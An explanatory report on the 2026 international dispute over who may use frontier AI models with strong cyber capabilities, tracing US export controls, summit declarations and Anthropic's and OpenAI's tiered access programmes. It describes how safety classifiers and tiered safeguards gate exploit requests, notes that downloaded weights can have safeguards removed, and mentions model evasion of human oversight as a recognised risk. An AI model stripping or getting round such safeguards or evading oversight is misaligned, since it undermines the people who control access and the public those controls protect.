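# Who gets access to the most capable AI models: the dispute in international forums

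## What does access to a frontier AI model mean, and who controls it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that American companies currently develop the most powerful ones. People and organisations in other countries mostly use them over the internet, and in 2026 governments began to argue about who may use them. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from two models made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Three days later, at a G7 summit in Evian, France, representatives of several allied governments asked the US commerce secretary about an exemption for "trusted partners". The governments reached no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

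The frontier has no official definition, and it moves as companies release new models. US policy has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which President Trump created on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The term applies to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a July report to US lawmakers, notes that the order does not define the term.

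A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without going through its developer. Most American frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers or those of a cloud company. Users get remote access, meaning they send requests and receive answers without receiving the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Several Chinese companies release strong models this way.

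### Five kinds of access

Officials and companies use "access" to mean at least five different things, and someone may have one of them without having any of the others.

Users have the most independence when they hold a model's weights. A developer can publish the weights or give a copy to a chosen customer. A government can prevent this in advance with an export control, a law that requires a government licence before anyone sends an item abroad or releases it to a foreign person. Once the weights are published, neither the developer nor the government can take them back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts this with remote access, where the company serving the model can monitor its users, slow them down, cut them off, repair the model and eventually retire it. People who download weights can retrain them, merge them with other models, remove the safeguards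 and upload the result for others to alter again. The developer cannot control those copies, and safety tests on the original do not carry over to them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also treats the inability to recall a model as the main difficulty with open-weight release. The same inability makes open weights attractive to a foreign government that worries about being cut off.

In everyday use, access means general public use, where anyone in a country the developer serves can sign up and use the model remotely. The developer grants this access and can end it at will. A cloud company that hosts the model can also stop serving it, and a government with authority over the developer can order a shutdown. Access can end quickly, as it did on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived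 at 5:21pm Eastern time, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Amazon's cloud business said late that Friday that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported.

The order applied only to foreign nationals. But Americans lost access to the models too, because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Restoring access took much longer than removing it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

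Public users may not get everything a model can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work. Since July, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 has answered any request to Fable 5 that a classifier blocks. A government that asks for "access to the model" therefore has to say which version it means.

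Mythos 5 is an example of restricted release, in which only users whom the developer or a government has approved may use a model. Anthropic chose its users through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a graded system, which it set out on 7 May in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The company illustrated the grades with a known software flaw:

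- A member of the public who asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits the flaw gets a refusal, or an offer of safer help such as a tool that checks for affected versions.
- A security worker whom OpenAI has vetted gets the code, along with instructions for using it to confirm that a repair works.
- If the vetted worker then asks the model to run the attack against a live system, it refuses. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview that OpenAI offers to a smaller group under closer monitoring, carries out the request.

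OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The smaller group with access to it therefore mainly gets help with requests that GPT-5.5 would refuse.

A developer can end a restricted release as fast as a public one, because users reach the model remotely in both cases. The order in which users regain access may depend on where they are. On 26 June, the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of its partners, including those abroad.

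Accounts differ on who now approves the users. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In July an unnamed person told CNBC that future releases of this kind would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both statements may be accurate on paper, because the June executive order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. But OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the government's action against Anthropic, and a company in that position may not feel very free to decline.

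The term "trusted partner" has no public legal definition, and its meaning varies. Anthropic has applied it to organisations that it selected itself. In the executive order, it covers users whom a developer and the federal government choose together. The diplomats at Evian meant countries as well as companies.

In pre-release testing, a government body or outside evaluator gets access to a model before launch to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides this access into three levels. "Black-box" access, the lowest level, lets testers send requests and read the answers, with minimal background information, and may be enough for a minor update. "Grey-box" access comes with substantial information and suits a release with a large jump in capability. "White-box" access lets testers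 examine the inside of the model and gives them comprehensive information about it.

Developers grant this access, usually voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the US government since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the June order, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before other trusted partners receive it. A developer can withdraw a tester's access by withholding its next model, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US officials test new models first, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

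Testing a model does not give anyone a right to use it. AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch on 9 June, but this did not secure access for British users three days later.

Some governments and companies receive only information about a model, usually in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic published one in April for Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The developer decides what to include and can disclose less next time, although it cannot withdraw what it has already published. Governments also withhold information. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August the White House went over its framework for vetting new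 models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and had no plans to publish it. A foreign government that was not briefed could not read the rules that might determine when its agencies see a model.

### Why cyber capability set off the dispute

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider crash the program, steal data or take control of the machine. Security workers call such a mistake a vulnerability and the code that takes advantage of it an exploit. The program's maintainers fix the vulnerability by issuing a patch, which every user then has to install. Until recently, only a few skilled people could find serious vulnerabilities, and many went unnoticed for years.

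Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The maintainers have since patched all of these.

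An attacker could have used the same findings to break in. Attackers and defenders do the same work to find a vulnerability and differ only in what they do with it. A developer often can't tell from a request what the user intends, since a criminal may ask for the same exploit that a defender needs to check that a patch works. Blocking such requests for everyone would also block the people who protect hospitals and power grids, while allowing them for everyone would help attackers. Developers can instead allow them only for selected users, so the question has become which countries and firms to trust.

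Timing makes the choice more contentious, because much of what is at stake is a head start of a few months. Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. By 2 June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and patching them. An organisation with early access can use the interval to repair its own systems. Those without it benefit when a shared program such as Linux is patched, but nobody is searching the software that only they use. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos by early May, and that such models led the Trump administration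 to start acting as a gatekeeper despite its opposition to AI regulation.

### Companies, governments and forums

Anthropic develops the Claude models, including Fable and Mythos. OpenAI develops ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. The chief executives of all three attended a working lunch with the G7 leaders in June.

The US Commerce Department administers the export controls that it used against Anthropic's models. It also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested GPT-5.6 before the government lifted its restrictions, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that coordinates US cybersecurity policy, made the request to hold new models back from British testers, according to the Politico report that Stan summarises. Shortly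 before the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman, the company's chief executive, describing the talks before the release as a "collaborative back and forth".

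AISI is the British government body that tests frontier models for capabilities and risk of misuse. Britain set it up after the first AI safety summit in 2023. In October the US administration dropped its objection to early British testing, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU's AI Act. In July it published an action plan whose aims include secure access to advanced models. The Commission can regulate models sold in Europe, but it has no general power to make an American company sell them there.

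The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or means of enforcement. Its leaders negotiate joint statements, which are political promises that each government may or may not carry out under its own law. Even if all seven leaders endorsed a trusted-partner scheme, the US Commerce Department would still decide whether a foreign user needed a licence, and a later president could abandon the scheme without breaking any treaty.

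The United Nations has 193 member states, most of which had no seat at Evian. Its General Assembly can recommend AI policies to them but cannot impose any. The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026.

### Main events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. | Anthropic |
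| 5 May | Google, Microsoft and xAI join US government pre-release testing. | Axios |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on frontier models and cybersecurity. | White House |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both for everyone. | Anthropic |
| 15 June | Representatives of G7 members raise a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary at Evian. | The Next Web |
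| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies with US government approval. | Axios |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. | Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to the public. | Fortune |
| 4 August | The White House reviews its model-vetting framework with companies and does not publish it. | Forlini |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US testing is complete. | Stan |
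| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US administration has reversed that request. | The Straits Times |

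## How did access come onto the agenda of AI summits?

The governments that met at Evian in June 2026 had been signing joint texts about AI, none of them legally binding, since the autumn of 2023. The early texts dealt mainly with testing advanced models for danger. By February 2026, when governments met in New Delhi, the texts were mostly about spreading the technology. Their wording only partly supports the conclusion that AI diplomacy moved from safety to access.

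| Date | Text | Who joined it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 leaders | Yes | No |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Yes | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
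| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement | More than 50 countries and the European Commission | No | Yes |
| 17 June 2025 | Kananaskis statement | G7 leaders | Yes | No |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

China joined the three texts with the most signatories, but none of those in which governments planned to work together on testing models. A circle of preferred partners therefore existed more than two years before anyone at Evian asked for one.

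### Testing models, from Hiroshima to Seoul

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 drew up a voluntary code for organisations that build advanced AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* called on developers to test each model at several stages, particularly before release, and to use independent outside testers as well as their own staff. It also called on them to publish safety results for every significant new model and, where appropriate, share evaluation reports with public authorities. G7 leaders welcomed the code on 30 October in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

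The code already covered the kind of capability that caused the trouble in 2026. It told developers to check whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but added that such skills could be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". It left that decision to the developer and gave no guidance on who should then be allowed to use the skills. It mentioned access to models only to restrict it, telling developers to keep weights in a secure environment that few people could enter, to prevent theft and unauthorised release.

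Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the 28 countries represented, including China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including safety testing. They said little about the use of AI beyond wanting to narrow the digital divide and help developing countries build up their own capacity.

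On the second day, leaders or representatives of ten countries and the EU met with ten companies in a smaller group. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral AI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that developers and governments would work together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security and society, before and after deployment.

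At this session, each government accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated the models "developed within their countries". It would work, as appropriate, with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Countries where a model was due to be deployed could expect to hear the results if sharing them was safe. These commitments are narrower than a promise that allied governments would see new models early, which is how people sometimes cite the session. Most of the ten companies were American, so in practice the US government had the main role and could decide which other governments to bring in.

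The participants did state that these arrangements did not affect governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens from models deployed on their territory, which gave other countries an argument to use. Britain was also ambitious about its own role. At the summit it launched the AI Safety Institute, now AISI, and said the institute's first task was to be ready to assess the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. Since few of those would be British, the plan depended on foreign companies giving it access to their models, but the word "access" appears in neither Bletchley text.

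The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was friendlier to business and to poorer countries. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They attached a plan for their testing bodies to cooperate, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Under it, governments might share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, develop tests together, and build an international network. They did not commit to sharing the models themselves.

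Ministers from a wider group met the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published in The World and Japan Database, lists 27 countries. Mexico and New Zealand had joined since Bletchley, while China, Brazil and Ireland were missing. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds together.

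The ministers' examples of severe risk were a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons and its ability to evade human oversight. They did not include cyberattacks among these examples, although the US government would base its own threshold on cyber capability two years later.

Unlike the Bletchley participants, the Seoul ministers committed to "facilitating access to AI-related resources" for small firms, start-ups, universities and individuals, while protecting intellectual property. They also wanted AI's benefits to be shared equitably. The United States signed under the Biden administration, so the agenda had widened before the change of government in Washington.

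Sixteen companies signed a separate set of promises in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the signatories, which include two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, although China's government was absent from the ministerial statement. The companies promised to assess and manage risks when developing and deploying frontier models, and to be appropriately transparent about their approach with outsiders, including governments.

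### Vance's speech in Paris

France dropped "safety" from the name of the third summit, the AI Action Summit. President Macron hosted it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-host. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that discussion of AI's risks had been pushed aside. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025). The statement's priorities included making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides, and making it safe and trustworthy. India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 other countries signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

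The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, explained the new American position in a speech on the second day. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). His subject was "AI opportunity". He argued that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He was also suspicious of large companies that asked for safety rules, because such rules can protect established firms from newcomers. This is a serious objection, even for people who believe the risks are real. At the end of the speech, Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain but said the priority now had to be opportunity (lmmx, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025).

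Vance also said he wanted American AI to be the world standard and the United States to be the "partner of choice" for foreign countries and businesses. He said the administration would ensure the most powerful systems were built in the United States with American chips, and would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. It would work with allies to protect American AI and chips from theft and keep hostile states from obtaining dangerous capabilities.

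Vance therefore treated foreign countries as either partners, who would buy American AI and help guard it, or adversaries, who would go without. He did not discuss what would happen if Washington decided a model was too dangerous even for its partners. An ally in the audience could reasonably have taken the speech as an offer to supply AI if the ally went easy on American companies and avoided Chinese technology.

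The policy towards adversaries predates the Trump administration. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million Nvidia chips, deliberately made less powerful, have since reached China through grey markets. The dispute over those controls was already about access, but to hardware. Unlike remote access, chips can be smuggled across a border, and the buyer can keep using them.

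Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but served liberty in the right ones. He used the comparison to argue against holding AI back, but it is at least as relevant to restricted release, where someone has to decide who should get access.

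The speech did not cancel the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, but these were political promises that a new administration could stop building on. Much of the practical work continued, including the US government's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and AISI's tests of American models. Britain had also declined to sign the Paris statement, but it kept its institute running.

The commitments lost American support at the summits. The next two texts that the United States signed, at Kananaskis and New Delhi, included no plans for governments to test frontier models together. Foreign testers then depended more on the companies' goodwill and on Washington not objecting, though it did object for a short time in the autumn of 2026.

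It is hard to say how much of this was Vance's doing. The hosts had their own reasons to talk about growth. French organisers hoped the Paris summit would bring investment to Europe's AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). The Seoul texts had already put innovation next to safety. Vance's speech probably sped up a change that was under way, and it made clear that the United States, which had the strongest developers, would not resist it.

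### Kananaskis and New Delhi

Four months after Paris, the G7 leaders, now including President Trump, met at Kananaskis in Canada. All seven agreed on a statement about using AI more widely, dated 17 June (G7, 2025). They promised to speed up the use of AI in public services, help small firms adopt it, and deal with its demand for electricity. They mentioned national security in general terms but did not use the word "safety".

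The Kananaskis statement has a separate heading for access, under which the leaders undertook to work with developing countries "to increase access to AI for everyone". They said they would invest in local projects and voluntarily share "knowledge and access to AI on mutually agreed terms" with local universities. They also wanted small companies in their own countries to have computing power and to use both open and closed models effectively. Later that year, the G7 industry and technology ministers reported work on a catalogue of open-source AI tools that governments could share (G7, 2025).

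All the participants at the Kananaskis summit presented themselves as providers of access. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain offered to help others get AI and gave no sign of worrying about their own supply, though several of them asked for an exemption a year later.

New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) records that endorsements of the summit's declaration rose to 91 after the meeting. The list of endorsers in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. Governments that disagree about so much could sign the same text partly because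 it committed them to very little; the word "voluntary" appears ten times in its few pages.

The declaration's first theme is "Democratizing AI Resources". The signatories recognise that all countries need affordable access to AI resources to develop, adopt and deploy AI. They "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a non-binding framework for spreading basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. They also see a role for open-source applications "where appropriate". On security, they favour voluntary, industry-led measures and suitable policy frameworks, and they welcome a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not mention testing before release, and it too omits the word "safety".

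Less than four months after the New Delhi summit, the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban did not break any promise made at the summit. The signatories had not defined "AI resources", and the passages on access cover connectivity, infrastructure and affordability, not the continued availability of a particular American model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview seven weeks after the summit, so no model of that kind was publicly known when the delegates met.

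### Did diplomacy move from safety to access?

The word "access" does not appear in the Bletchley texts, and the New Delhi text does not mention "safety". The participants changed too. Bletchley brought together 28 countries to discuss frontier risks, while New Delhi drew about four times as many, most of which have no frontier developer to supervise and a strong interest in obtaining affordable AI. At Evian, allies took their request to the official in charge of US export controls. Company chiefs also attended Evian, but this is weaker evidence of a change because ten companies had sat with government leaders at Bletchley.

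Access to models was part of the safety agenda from the beginning. Pre-release testing is a form of access, and at Bletchley governments were already discussing who should carry it out and who should hear the results. They referred to governments with "aligned interests", a phrase close to the "trusted partners" of 2026. In September 2026 the White House asked that American officials test new models before AISI does. This went against the spirit of cooperation at Bletchley, although the 2023 statement had given the leading role to the country where a model is developed.

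Developing countries were also pressing for AI well before 2026. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution whose title combined "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with sustainable development. The leaders in Seoul welcomed it two months later. At Kananaskis, the G7 leaders linked their promise to close digital divides with the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, and acknowledged that developing countries feared exclusion from the new technology. China offered a response to that fear that did not depend on American companies. It promoted open-source AI as a way to make the technology accessible, the Associated Press reported from Paris.

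Safety also stayed on the agenda in 2026. The UN's scientific panel issued a preliminary report in July, and in November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported. The United States, which had declined to discuss safety at the Paris summit, brought back testing for dangerous capabilities in a June executive order, but it treated the testing as a security matter and kept it under domestic control.

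The "safety to access" account also treats two different requests as one. In New Delhi, countries wanted the connections, computing power, skills and affordable tools needed to use AI at all. A ministry can meet much of that need with an open-weight model some months behind the best. At Evian, allies wanted assured access to a few specific models because those models give defenders a head start. Older models don't provide that head start, and a charter on diffusion would not give allies access to the newer ones.

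Access was therefore an old subject, but it became much more important in the spring of 2026, when a model's cyber skills made early use valuable for national defence. For the first time, rich allies of the United States had to ask for access. They had previously written about testing as US partners and about access as donors to poorer countries, assuming that American companies would keep selling to them. None of these texts promised allies continued use of a model, so they had no such commitment to cite when the US order of 12 June cut off their citizens.

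## How did AI companies choose which countries and firms could use their cyber models?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules for who could use the cyber models they introduced in April 2026, because no summit agreement had settled the question. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, most of which it had picked. OpenAI took applications and planned to approve thousands of people. The two companies' access rules had become fairly similar by October, but the early difference helps explain why the EU had OpenAI's models months before it had Anthropic's.

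### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners, all headquartered in the United States. They were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which its announcement did not name. At least two of the organisations with access were in the federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, and the National Security Agency was testing the model. Maintainers of open-source software, the freely shared code that many other programs depend on, could apply through a separate scheme.

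Anthropic expected members to search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities, test finished programs without seeing the code behind them, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic covered much of the cost at first, with up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview period, members would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. (A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word.)

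On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members of the project, in more than 15 countries. It looked for organisations for which a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were suppliers whose software other companies and governments use. The new members also included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which the first round had mostly missed. Anthropic had discussed the expansion with its existing partners and the US government for several weeks. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

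Anthropic did not name the new members or their countries, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) reported that India was one of the countries. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* listed NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as reported participants. Ten days after the announcement, the US order of 12 June cut off foreign users, and American members regained access first.

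In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results to organisations that did not have access to the model. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access carries the most risk, because a user who can type anything can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and send back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside their products on similar terms. A hospital abroad might benefit from the model this way without applying to use it.

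On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its smaller scheme for vetted security workers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the combined programme, which has three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members moved to the third tier, Specialized Access. Individuals such as independent researchers can apply only for the first, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*. At each higher tier, the safeguards block fewer requests and Anthropic requires more proof of identity and better security, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum (*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026)).

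Participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can investigate misuse later. Those in the first tier have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which are strings of characters that let anyone holding them use the account. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. The trade is harder for a foreign government agency to accept, because an American company may end up with a record of the flaws in the agency's systems.

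### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was open to applicants from the start. Individuals verify their identity on ChatGPT's website and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. In mid-April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's general model that refuses fewer security requests.

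According to OpenAI's action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), the company considers who the applicant is, what they want to do, how well they protect their own systems, and how much their work would protect others. Users of the more powerful or permissive versions take on heavier obligations, including legal declarations, minimum security standards and closer monitoring.

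Automated systems check requests as they arrive. OpenAI also reviews activity afterwards and compares it with intelligence about known attackers, which may reveal that someone has taken over an approved account. If it finds a problem, it can block more kinds of request, cut the user's quota, require a new login, move the user down a tier or remove them.

OpenAI's later tiers are called Daybreak. The first, Daybreak Blue, uses the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI recommends it as a starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red uses GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained more specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*, the company tested both models on complex hacking requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. Sol succeeded with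 1.5% of the requests and Cyber with 95%. Refusals probably explain part of the gap, since OpenAI made Cyber less likely to refuse such requests. OpenAI said it would closely monitor the organisations using Red.

| Tier | Who it is for | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Help with security monitoring, responding to attacks and analysing malicious software |
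| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Help with penetration tests and other simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, including former Glasswing members | The fewest blocked requests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Most vetted defenders | Help with finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations doing advanced security tests | A specialised model that also develops exploits |

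### A small circle or wide vetted access?

Anthropic limited access to Mythos at first because it did not think its safeguards were robust enough for a general release of the model's cyber capabilities. In June it said that, to its knowledge, no other developer had safeguards robust enough to release capabilities at that level either. Until it did, it wanted to give the model to organisations that could protect the most people, whose patches would also help people in countries without access. The public release of Fable 5 a week later did little for ordinary security teams, because its safeguards blocked the capabilities they most wanted.

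OpenAI argued in its action plan that limiting such models to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge". It said criminals were already using weaker models to write malicious software and improve their phishing, and stronger capabilities would soon spread beyond a few American companies, so defenders had to move first. Many defenders work for small hospitals, school districts and water companies, which would never be on a list of 50 partners and often could not run a frontier model themselves. OpenAI planned to reach these organisations through security companies and other intermediaries. It repeated the argument in a statement to Nextgov/FCW, reported in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, calling "responsible, trusted access" the better path.

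Anthropic and OpenAI partly agreed on access. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and OpenAI limited its most permissive models to a smaller group. The companies differed mainly over how soon to widen access and how much to rely on vetting.

The results so far are inconclusive. When Anthropic (2026) launched a new effort to protect critical infrastructure and open-source software on 8 October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A larger membership might have helped, but if the bottleneck is checking and patching flaws, having more people look for them would mostly add to the backlog. OpenAI has to vet thousands of people correctly, and a single malicious person who gets approved or steals an account could do serious damage.

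### OpenAI's first foreign users

A week after releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 US government security specialists in Washington. The same week, it began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios reported that the aim was to get these governments vetted and signed up. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

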